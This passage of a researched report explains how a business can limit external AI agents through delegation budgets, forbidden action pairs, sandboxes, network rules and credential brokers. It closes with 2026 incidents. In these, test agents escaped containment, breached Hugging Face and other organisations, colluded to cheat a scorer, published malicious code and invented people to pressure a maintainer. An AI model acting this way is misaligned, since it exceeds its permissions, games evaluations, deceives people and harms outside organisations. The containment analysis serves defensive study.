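The proof compares each agent only with the one above it, so it doesn't cover several sub-agents working side by side. Three sub-agents with budgets of 0.5 each could use 1.5 in total, even if the agent above them had only 0.8 left. The gateway can prevent this by keeping one count for the whole session, but the theorem doesn't require this. The design also has no spending limit. Its six limits cover chain length, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and the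 amount of computation. The wholesaler would have to add a spending limit and count it in one place.

### Harmless permissions that do harm together

Suppose the wholesaler lets the quoting agent place orders and correct delivery addresses. An order that goes to the warehouse is harmless, and so is a changed address if nothing is on its way there. But an agent with both permissions can send the wholesaler's goods to a stranger. Splitting the permissions between two sub-agents doesn't help if the same attacker controls both.

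Muruaga's gateway records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any that would complete a forbidden pair. The second theorem in *Bounded Agents* is that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if that outcome requires at least one forbidden pair. This holds because one action in the pair must come second, and by then the gateway has recorded the first and will refuse the second.

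The theorem assumes that the list covers every forbidden outcome, that it doesn't change during the session and that the gateway processes requests one at a time. Some attacks avoid every forbidden pair by taking an extra step, such as copying a confidential document into an internal file before sending it to a colleague, so the gateway can also forbid longer sequences. These rules can also block legitimate work. For example, after a genuine change of address, the agent couldn't place another order in that session unless whoever started the task had declared that it needed both actions.

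Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. The test imitated an agent under an attacker's full control by inserting the benchmark's harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway, depending on the domain and type of attack, and in none with it. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and of attacks that manipulated records or bookings from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. These last two reductions came mainly from a different check, which compares each action with the declared purpose of the task.

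On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The gateway failed to stop 60.4 per cent of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, because these needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. An example would be ordering 40 unwanted cases of floor cleaner.

The protection also made agents less useful. In tests with a working model, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval for high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them. Muruaga chose the forbidden combinations for each domain, so the zeros show that the gateway enforces a good list, but not that a wholesaler could write one. The tests also used simulated tasks, and Muruaga designed the attacks meant to evade the gateway.

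An external agent creates two further difficulties. The gateway checks combinations of actions only within a session, so an attacker can avoid the check by taking the two actions in separate sessions. The wholesaler should keep the history under the grant number, or even under the supplier's name. The gateway also can't detect a combination unless it sees both actions, and it can't see what the supplier does with data that has already left the wholesaler's systems.

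### Agents that are copied, replaced or restored

Some agents rewrite their own code, and a supplier may run several versions at once. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has permission to spend 100 units and creates two improved versions of itself. If the host checks each version separately and lets each spend the original 100 units, the two can together spend 200.

Their solution is to divide the original agent's remaining authority among its successors. If the agent had a budget of *b* and has spent *d*, the budgets of its successors must satisfy

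*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b* − *d*.

If the quoting agent has spent 1,900 of its 5,000 euros, two successors could receive at most 3,100 euros between them, such as 2,000 and 1,100. The host deactivates the original and activates its successors in a single step. Zhu and Wang prove that if every later split follows the same rule, the total never exceeds the original budget. Muruaga's theorem lacks this limit on agents working side by side. Zhu and Wang's working version also forbids two active successors from holding the same permission, so only one could place orders. This is safer but would be inconvenient for a supplier that wants several ordering agents.

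The host also has to replace an agent in one step. If it activates the new version but crashes before deactivating the old one, both can act. A restored version counts as a new one, as described earlier, and no new version can approve itself. The approval has to come from someone whom the version's proposer doesn't control.

Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions through two interfaces, and all 64 results were as expected. The system also passed tests with 16 simulated crashes and 32 sets of competing requests. They chose these cases themselves. Their working version doesn't verify the identity of whoever sends a command, although their proofs assume that it does. The proofs also assume that the host registers every version before it acts.

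The wholesaler can't guarantee that the supplier registers every version. The supplier could copy its agent and the agent's private key to ten machines, and the wholesaler would see ten streams of valid requests from what looks like one agent. But if the wholesaler counts all spending under grant 4471, the ten copies together can't spend more than 5,000 euros. The shared total is the more dependable protection because it works even if the wholesaler doesn't know how many agents are using the grant.

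### What common frameworks provide

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that connects a model to tools and other agents. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether common frameworks limit the authority agents can pass on. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and asked whether the agent could then exceed the authority delegated to it.

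They considered four threats: an attacker tricks an agent into misusing its authority, steals a token, gets an agent to use permissions its task doesn't need, or takes over a sub-agent. From these they derived eight requirements. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 version of the authorisation rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The table shows what each provides by default:

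| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace delegated authority back to a person | No | Partly |
| Only narrow authority when delegating | No | No |
| Tie each token to its holder | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived tokens | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make revocations take effect promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
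| Enforce permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi point out that the three frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add these protections themselves. The results for MCP are less certain, because a second table in the paper has different ratings for its key replacement, revocation and logging. Both tables list MCP as not narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another.

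No existing standard meets all eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that macaroons fully meet three: they make delegated authority traceable, can only narrow it, and allow enforcement outside the model. Macaroons don't replace keys or keep a log. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore built an *authorisation broker*, a program that combines several existing methods and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token.

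The difference between 1.5 and 8,100 largely reflects the design of the test. The sub-agents could do exactly what their small tasks required, while the shared token allowed everything by definition. The broker also failed when an attacker could present the victim's identity as well as its token. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and they haven't released the broker for others to test. The finding about the frameworks is easier to verify because anyone can inspect their code. It suggests that the wholesaler shouldn't rely on the supplier's framework to narrow the grant before other agents receive it.

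### One agent serving several people

An agent can also receive authority from several people at once. Suppose a buyer and a sales manager at the wholesaler both use the quoting agent. The buyer is allowed to see rival suppliers' quotes, the sales manager can see customers' prices, and both can see stock levels.

When an agent works for both the buyer and the sales manager, the host is better off issuing a separate token for each request, limited, as Thakker recommends, to what both the agent and the person asking may do. If the host instead gave the agent everything that either person may see, the agent would be a confused deputy, and the buyer could get customers' prices by asking it. Giving it only what both people may see would be safe, but it could then do little more than report quantities on hand. The agent must also keep a separate memory for each person, or it might repeat to the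 buyer what it learned while helping the sales manager. If it writes to both of them at once, the message should contain only what both may see.

Separate tokens don't determine what information the agent may pass on. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document needn't include permission to send it to someone else. For example, the sales manager may ask the agent to brief a customer using files that also contain other customers' prices. In many current systems, the language model has to decide what to leave out.

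*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make this decision. Its benchmark has 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent searches a user's files and messages and then writes to a colleague or an outsider. In the standard setting, each task has four items the recipient needs and four sensitive items the recipient shouldn't see. A *violation* means the agent disclosed at least one of the sensitive items.

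| Model | Tasks with a violation | Necessary items passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models generally disclosed sensitive material less often to outsiders than to colleagues. GPT-5, for example, did so in 16.7 per cent of messages to outsiders and 41.7 per cent of messages between colleagues of equal rank. GPT-5's overall violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources for it to consult that the user had not checked for sensitive material.

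These figures are only indirect evidence about an agent with several users, because each agent in the test worked for one person. A language model wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, though it agreed with human judges in 83 to 91 per cent of cases. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. But greater capability may not be enough, since the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones.

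Instructions helped a little. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but it then passed on only 81.0 per cent of the necessary items. Asking it to consider whether each item suited the recipient gave a violation rate of 22.1 per cent, with 84.9 per cent of the necessary items passed on. That method comes from *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025), which also describes an earlier design, AirGapAgent. In this design, one model selects the data that a task needs, and a second model, which sees only that selection, deals with outsiders. An outsider therefore can't get the second model to reveal anything else, but the first model may still select too much.

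Ordinary code can filter the wholesaler's tables before they reach any model, removing every row and column that the recipient is not allowed to see. This is harder with e-mails and meeting notes, where a customer's price may appear in the same sentence as a delivery date. The wholesaler could keep such documents away from the shared agent or have someone check each message before it goes out.

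## What a sandbox limits and what it does not

The host uses a grant to decide which requests to accept, but a program may have other ways to reach the same data. It might read a file directly from the disk, or exploit a bug in the software that opens a price list. A sandbox closes such routes by withholding resources, so it is best described by listing what it withholds. A sandbox for the wholesaler's spreadsheet reader, for example, might withhold all passwords, all network connections and every file except the spreadsheet. A program described only as "sandboxed" may still be able to delete the customer database if the sandbox blocks only network connections, or send spam if it blocks only access to the database.

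### Where the agent runs

The quoting agent has so far run on the supplier's machines, where the wholesaler can't sandbox it. Suppose the supplier offers to deliver the agent as a program that the wholesaler runs itself. The wholesaler could then sandbox the whole agent, cut its connections and stop it at any time, and the stock tables would never have to leave the wholesaler's systems. But the wholesaler would be running a stranger's code on its own hardware, where a flaw in the sandbox could expose everything else.

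The enclosed agent would probably still need a language model, and few wholesalers can run a large one themselves. *Tide* (2026) describes cloud platforms where the sandbox holds the program that assembles the prompts and carries out the model's tool calls. That program calls a model service for each step, so whatever the agent puts in a prompt leaves the sandbox. If the supplier owns the account with the model service, it may be able to read the stock figures there. The wholesaler could avoid this by having the agent call the model through the wholesaler's own account.

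If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the wholesaler receives only its messages, files and requests, and has to sandbox its own software that reads them. For example, if the agent sends a price list as a spreadsheet, a malicious file could exploit a bug in the wholesaler's import program and run an attacker's code with that program's permissions. If the program has no network connection or database password, the attacker's code can only read that spreadsheet and produce a list of prices. The same restrictions help if the wholesaler uses an AI assistant to read the agent's messages, although an attacker could manipulate the assistant with a written instruction, without exploiting a bug.

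The list of prices still has to reach the database. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that splits a task into stages with different permissions and connects them by pipes, which carry data from one stage to the next. The stage that reads untrusted material has no network connection, and the stage with a connection never receives that material. At the wholesaler, the import program could turn the spreadsheet into rows of product numbers and prices, and a second program could check each row and write it to the database. Wang and Zheng point out that their tool controls what each stage can reach but not what it passes on. A hijacked import program can still produce false prices. The second program would catch a price of 90,000 euros for a case of lemonade, but would probably miss an 8 per cent increase.

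### How strong the walls are, and what they cost

Every operating system has a *kernel*, the central part that controls the hardware, the files and the network. Programs use these through *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a sandboxed program can reach. The mechanisms below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

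*WebAssembly* is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, the runtime. According to *Self-Hosted WebAssembly Runtime for Runtime-Neutral Checkpoint/Restore in Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026), the runtime checks the code before running it, then checks that each memory access stays within the program's own block of memory. The program can use a resource only through an explicit capability (*Kirin*, 2026), much like the references that Hardy proposed for files. The program shares the runtime's process and the host's kernel, so a bug in the runtime could expose both. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports that a set of numerical calculations on a small device took 23.6 per cent longer in WebAssembly than as ordinary compiled code. For agents, a bigger drawback may be that many of the tools they use aren't available in this format.

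A *system-call filter* makes the kernel refuse calls that a program does not need. The program still shares the whole kernel but can reach less of it. *SysComb* (2026) measured the delay for one of the simplest Linux calls, which took 166 nanoseconds without a filter and 217 with seccomp, the filter built into Linux. Checking the same call from a separate monitoring program took about 12,000 nanoseconds, because the processor had to switch to the monitor and back. Real programs spend most of their time on other work, so seccomp added only 0.1 per cent to response times for the web server Nginx, though it added 10 per cent for Lighttpd, another web server.

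A filter can't block system calls that the program needs. Across nine server programs, a single filter for each program blocked only 55.9 per cent of the calls that attackers' code most often uses. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files and network ports. In their own preliminary tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time and didn't measurably slow the Redis database.

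A *container* gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Aquifer* (2026) notes that one vulnerability in that kernel can compromise every customer on the server. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about a quarter of a second in Docker, the best-known container system, and Redis handled about 24 per cent fewer requests than it did unconfined. The overhead varies a good deal between programs. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) found that a small program for controlling a mobile network used 65 per cent more processor time in a container than without one, and 29 per cent more in WebAssembly. Both roughly tripled its memory use.

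A *user-space kernel* is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most of the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to the time taken to read files in sequence. This barely slowed the agents, because each call to a language model took between half a second and three seconds. If an agent waits two seconds for its model and then reads files for a tenth of a second, a 40 per cent increase in reading time lengthens the whole step by about 2 per cent.

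A *micro virtual machine*, or microVM, gives the program a small guest operating system with its own kernel. The microVM shares the host's physical machine and the host software that creates and runs virtual machines. *Tide* reports that microVMs are now the usual choice on agent platforms, where one server holds many customers' agents. Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, starts a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). At 0.3 seconds each, startups for a hundred jobs a day would take the wholesaler half a minute in total.

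Work that makes many system calls can slow down more under either method. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the rival product Edera, reports that Edera compiled the Linux kernel 5 per cent slower than Docker, 59 per cent faster than gVisor and 52 per cent faster than Kata, which runs containers inside microVMs. gVisor and Kata therefore took at least roughly 1.6 times as long as Docker. Separate kernels can also prevent some slowdowns. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), heavy memory use by neighbouring programs slowed containers and gVisor, which compete for the same locks in the host's kernel, but not Firecracker.

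With *separate hardware*, the agent and the host share only a network connection. The main cost is the machine, and programs may even run faster. Oracle ran the same Firecracker microVM on a virtual server and on a physical one, where it did 3.5 per cent more processor work and wrote to storage 16 per cent faster. Oracle rents out both kinds of server and calls the results illustrative. The wholesaler could run its import program on an old office computer with no access to the database.

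This order ranks the methods by strength, but a particular product may be weaker than its method allows. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed five products with their default settings. They listed 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited and tested how many a program inside each sandbox could reach.

| Product | Method | Kernel that the program sees | System calls the sandbox software may make | Risky features within reach |
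|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | An imitation of Linux | 84 | 5 of 14 |
| E2B | MicroVM | Its own | 55 | 7 of 14 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| Daytona | Container | The host's | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | Its own | Filter on 32 of 33 threads | 12 of 14 |

Arrakis did worst partly because it gave programs inside the sandbox access to a device for creating more virtual machines. The count is only a rough guide to risk, because a program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it. If the feature belongs to the guest's kernel in a microVM, the attacker also still has to escape the virtual machine.

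If the wholesaler itself ran the supplier's agent, a microVM on a machine without the customer database would probably be the best choice. Wang and Zheng, who built a lighter alternative, also recommend microVMs for hostile programs from several customers. A tight system-call filter might be enough for the import program, because the wholesaler chose that code and only the spreadsheets come from outside.

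### Network rules

A sandbox with an open network connection can stop an agent from damaging the host but not from sending data out. The usual remedy is a list of permitted destinations. *Tracekit Box* goes further and gives each microVM only the channels that the host chooses, so the agent has no general network connection. This would suit the quoting agent, which needs only the wholesaler's ordering service and a language model.

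Lists of permitted destinations have gaps. A name such as "prices.example" points to a numerical address, and an attacker who controls the name can point it to a different address after the check. Sandlock therefore looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and keeps the result. A permitted destination may also serve many customers. If the agent is allowed to fetch product sheets from a large file-sharing service, a hijacked agent might send the stock tables to an attacker's account there.

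Sandlock can restrict an agent to particular web pages and types of request, which would prevent such an upload. But most web traffic is encrypted, and Sandlock can read it only if the enclosed program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the traffic. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the destination. In one test, checking increased the time for a short message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible delay compared with a call to a language model.

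### Credential brokers and disposal

A *credential broker*, such as the proxy that Thakker recommends, uses passwords and keys on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives them and can't leak them. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP that keeps the broker from becoming a confused deputy. A person approves one precisely described operation, and the broker checks the approval and carries out only that operation.

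Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, give the example of an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent has to sign every change to the database, but the signing key stays in a hardware module, so an attacker who controls the agent can't copy it. The attacker can still use the module to sign a $10,000 refund for a $149 order. Saboo and Dong therefore also check the amount in a separate gateway.

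One agent writes short scripts to work out refunds, and each script runs in a new gVisor container. The container has no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory, a tenth of a processor core and five seconds to finish. The host then deletes the container, along with any file or program the script left inside, so an attacker has to start again with each task. Deletion can't recover information that has already left the container in the script's output. It also doesn't help if the template for new containers contains the attacker's code, because every copy will contain it too.

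Some tasks have to make lasting changes. Sandlock can keep a program's file changes separate from the real files until the host accepts or discards them. The wholesaler could use this to inspect a new price list before it replaces the old one. Sandlock can't hold back network messages in the same way.

### The supplier's case

The table shows which layers would stop each of eight attempted harms. It assumes that the wholesaler has set up each layer correctly and, in the local case, provides the language model.

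| Attempted harm | If the agent runs at the wholesaler | If the agent runs at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' prices | The sandbox contains no copy of them, and the enforcement point refuses requests | The enforcement point refuses requests |
| Send the three stock tables to a competitor | Network rules | Nothing, once the agent has read them |
| Steal the database password | The credential broker | The credential broker |
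| Take over the import program with a crafted spreadsheet | The sandbox around the import program | The same |
| Use up the server's memory or processor time | Resource limits on the agent | Limits on the size and number of requests |
| Leave a hidden program behind | Disposal of the agent's sandbox | Disposal of the import program's sandbox |
| Learn from timing what other programs are doing | Separate disks or hardware | Distance makes this much harder |
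| Order 5,000 euros of unwanted floor cleaner | Nothing, unless a review catches it | Nothing, unless a review catches it |

Running the agent locally protects the stock tables most, because the supplier never receives them in full. A sandbox that lets the agent place orders also lets it place bad ones, so running it locally does not help with the floor cleaner.

### Harm through permitted channels

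An agent can also leak information through its orders. Suppose the wholesaler runs the agent locally, with no network connection except the ordering service, but has left the customers' prices where the agent can read them. If the agent orders between 1 and 16 cases of each of ten products, it can choose from 16¹⁰ different orders, or about 1.1 trillion. A price below 100 euros has 9,999 possible values, so three prices have just under 1 trillion combinations. The agent can therefore encode three customers' prices in the quantities of a single order, which the wholesaler sends to the supplier. The order looks ordinary and, at 20 euros a case, costs at most 3,200 euros.

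The wholesaler could round quantities to the nearest ten cases to leave less room for a message, but it can't remove the channel without stopping the orders. Keeping the prices out of the sandbox would be better.

An agent can also misuse a permitted channel without any attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a benchmark that measured how often agents take actions nobody requested. Claude Code did this in none of the tests when the instructions stated what it was authorised to do, but the rate rose to 17.1 per cent without that statement. The agents already had permission to perform these actions, so a sandbox or grant that covered the original task might well have allowed the actions too.

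### Covert channels

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data. He found that blocking files and messages was not enough, because a program can also signal through a *covert channel*, a feature of the system that nobody intended for communication. For instance, it might keep the processor busy for one second to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while another program measures how slowly its own work runs. A *side channel* is similar, but the observed program leaks the information by accident.

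*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a side channel in Linux's *page cache*, the part of memory where the kernel keeps recently read file data. Reading a piece of a file is much faster if that piece is already in the cache. If two sandboxes use the same stored file, a program in one can time its own reads to work out which pieces the other has used recently.

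The signal was detectable in ordinary containers, in gVisor and in several kinds of virtual machine. It depended more on how storage was set up than on the type of sandbox. It persisted wherever sandboxes read shared files through the host's cache, and became much weaker or disappeared when they bypassed the cache or had their own disks. In a test on a WordPress website, timing revealed which of several actions a user or administrator had taken. The test wasn't a complete attack, and the information it revealed was coarse.

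The speed of a covert channel limits how much data a program can steal through it. At one bit a second, a program could send a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes but would need 93 days to send a one-megabyte table. For the wholesaler, covert channels are therefore mainly a threat to keys and passwords, which is another reason to keep those with a broker on a different machine.

### Misconfiguration

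A sandbox's limits also depend on whoever sets them up. Saboo and Dong's sample gateway is supposed to stop a refund larger than the 149-dollar order. Its code blocks a change to the orders table unless the command contains the text "149.00". An attacker could get a 10,000-dollar refund through by including that text elsewhere in the command, such as in the part that selects the order. The code is only a demonstration, but checking for a piece of text instead of the refund amount is an easy mistake to make.

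Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. One paper in Rashidi's survey tested 1,709 such lists from the software-sharing site GitHub. An attacker could get around 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them, depending on the type of trick. This supports the old rule of refusing everything the host has not expressly allowed.

A sound configuration can also become outdated. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that makers of isolation software usually had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but products built on that software could take more than a year to adopt a new version. E2B's default self-hosted installation used a version of Firecracker that its developers had selected 399 days earlier. The wholesaler therefore has to ask which isolation method a product uses and which version of the software it contains.

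### The gap between checking and using

A host may check one thing and then act on another, which security researchers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. Suppose the quoting agent sends a web address for its price list. The wholesaler's scanner downloads the file and finds nothing wrong, but the import program then downloads it again, and the supplier's server can send a harmful file the second time. The wholesaler can prevent this by downloading the file once, then scanning and importing that same copy.

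The gap can be much shorter inside a computer. When a program asks to open a connection, it usually gives the kernel the memory address of the destination. A monitor reads the destination and approves it, but another part of the program can replace it before the kernel reads it to open the connection. This is why seccomp checks a call's number and simple values but doesn't follow references to text such as file names.

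Sandlock closes the gap for network connections by copying the destination, checking the copy, and using that copy to open the connection on the program's behalf. For a request to start another program, it first freezes everything that could alter the request, and refuses the request if it can't. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that applies a similar idea to files and other objects. It identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow the request, then checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

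Agents make the problem worse because they may take seconds or minutes between checking something and acting on it, and it can change in the meantime. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks in which 12 per cent of the agents' runs contained such a flaw. Three countermeasures together, including a monitor for changes and a way of combining the check and the action in one tool, reduced this only to 8 per cent. To rule out the flaw, a host has to make the check and the action a single indivisible step, as it does when the ledger checks a delayed order before entering it.

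### Two fields that rarely meet

Sandboxes and grants have to work together, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. Rashidi's July 2026 survey examined this for coding agents. He searched for papers published since 2023 on the boundary between an agent's decisions and the files, networks, tools or operating system it acts on, excluding work that only tries to make models resist bad instructions. He confirmed each candidate's title, authors and main claim on its abstract page, then assigned it to one of 17 categories. This left 39 papers.

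The checking showed that a search summary had credited one paper with a detailed breakdown of 204 incident reports that did not appear in its abstract, and that two of the titles belonged to the same work. But Rashidi didn't repeat any of the experiments, so the survey's figures are only as reliable as the papers they come from.

Five of the papers proposed ways to isolate agents, and six proposed ways to control their permissions. None of the eleven compared an isolation method with a permission method on a shared benchmark. The papers therefore don't show whether a good sandbox would have stopped the attacks that a permission system stopped, or whether using both is better than using either alone.

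Part of this separation may come from Rashidi putting each paper in only one category. He counts AgentBound, a system for controlling tool servers, as access control, while Zhou and Zhang list it under execution confinement because it restricts what the servers' processes can do. He also acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive and that missing citations are indirect evidence. The lack of direct comparisons is harder to explain by labelling, and it leaves a wholesaler with little evidence on how to divide its money between the two.

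Rashidi suggests running both kinds of defense against the same set of attacks. For the wholesaler, that would mean testing a hijacked quoting agent with no protection, with only the sandbox, with only the grant, and with both. The attacks should include a crafted spreadsheet and an order for unwanted floor cleaner. The sandbox alone should contain the spreadsheet attack but let the agent spend without limit, while the grant alone should cap the spending but leave the import program exposed. The test would be most informative for attacks where it isn't obvious how much either defense would help, such as hiding prices in the quantities of an order.

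## How well containment has held in practice

Rashidi's comparison would be a planned experiment, but most of the evidence from 2026 comes from accidents. That summer, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against outside organisations without permission. The main cases arose in cybersecurity tests, which measure how well an agent can break into a practice target. The testers had deliberately switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

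### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI described the largest case in a technical report in August 2026. Each test agent ran in a separate container with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could install software from a shared package store inside OpenAI's research network. In July, some of them used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed.

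Using these tokens and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, the agents ran code on 41 of the site's production workers, which process users' datasets, and copied four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks.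 The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages through the store, and forbidden internet access | Training and tests continued |
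| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in to the store | Rebuilt the store, withdrew the agents' shared credential and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts linked to the store | Stopped the test |

Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another.

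Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems and nearly eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet through the store.

OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM. It is also adding two independent layers of network limits for risky work, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Automated monitors now check the models' reasoning and actions and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the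 break-in. However, a monitor had also raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff let the test continue. The new requirement to pause may therefore matter more than the new monitors.

### When the connection was already open

In other tests, agents reached the internet without having to break out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests involved an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

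In the most serious incident, a model extracted a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

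The earliest incidents date from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice them. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees some cause for optimism in this, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The Mythos 5 incident is a problem for containment that relies on instructions, because it shows that an agent can identify the right rule and still break it when it mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

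Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also announced wider monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents an open internet connection because they needed it to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI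 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

This activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. No agent had broken out of the virtual machines or tried to. AISI is now building finer network limits and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, since faulty instructions had led some of them to believe they couldn't.

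According to Noqta, Irregular has reported that an agent in one of its own tests used credentials it had found on a live website to operate on that site. Irregular then paused its evaluations, told those affected and corrected the configuration. This account is second-hand, but Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* says that Irregular plans to publish a white paper.

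### The hosts on the receiving end

Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's tests and the open-source maintainer were all hosts dealing with external agents, but unlike the wholesaler, they had never agreed to deal with them or issued them a grant. At Hugging Face, the agents first came in with real users' tokens, so a check on the token alone would have accepted them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a host may know little about an external agent. The company could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. It also didn't know that the agents belonged to one of its own customers or were taking a test.

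Even without knowing this, the company's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials within days. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, but when staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack code. Staff switched to an open model on their own machines. A host that plans to use AI to analyse attacks should test it before one happens.

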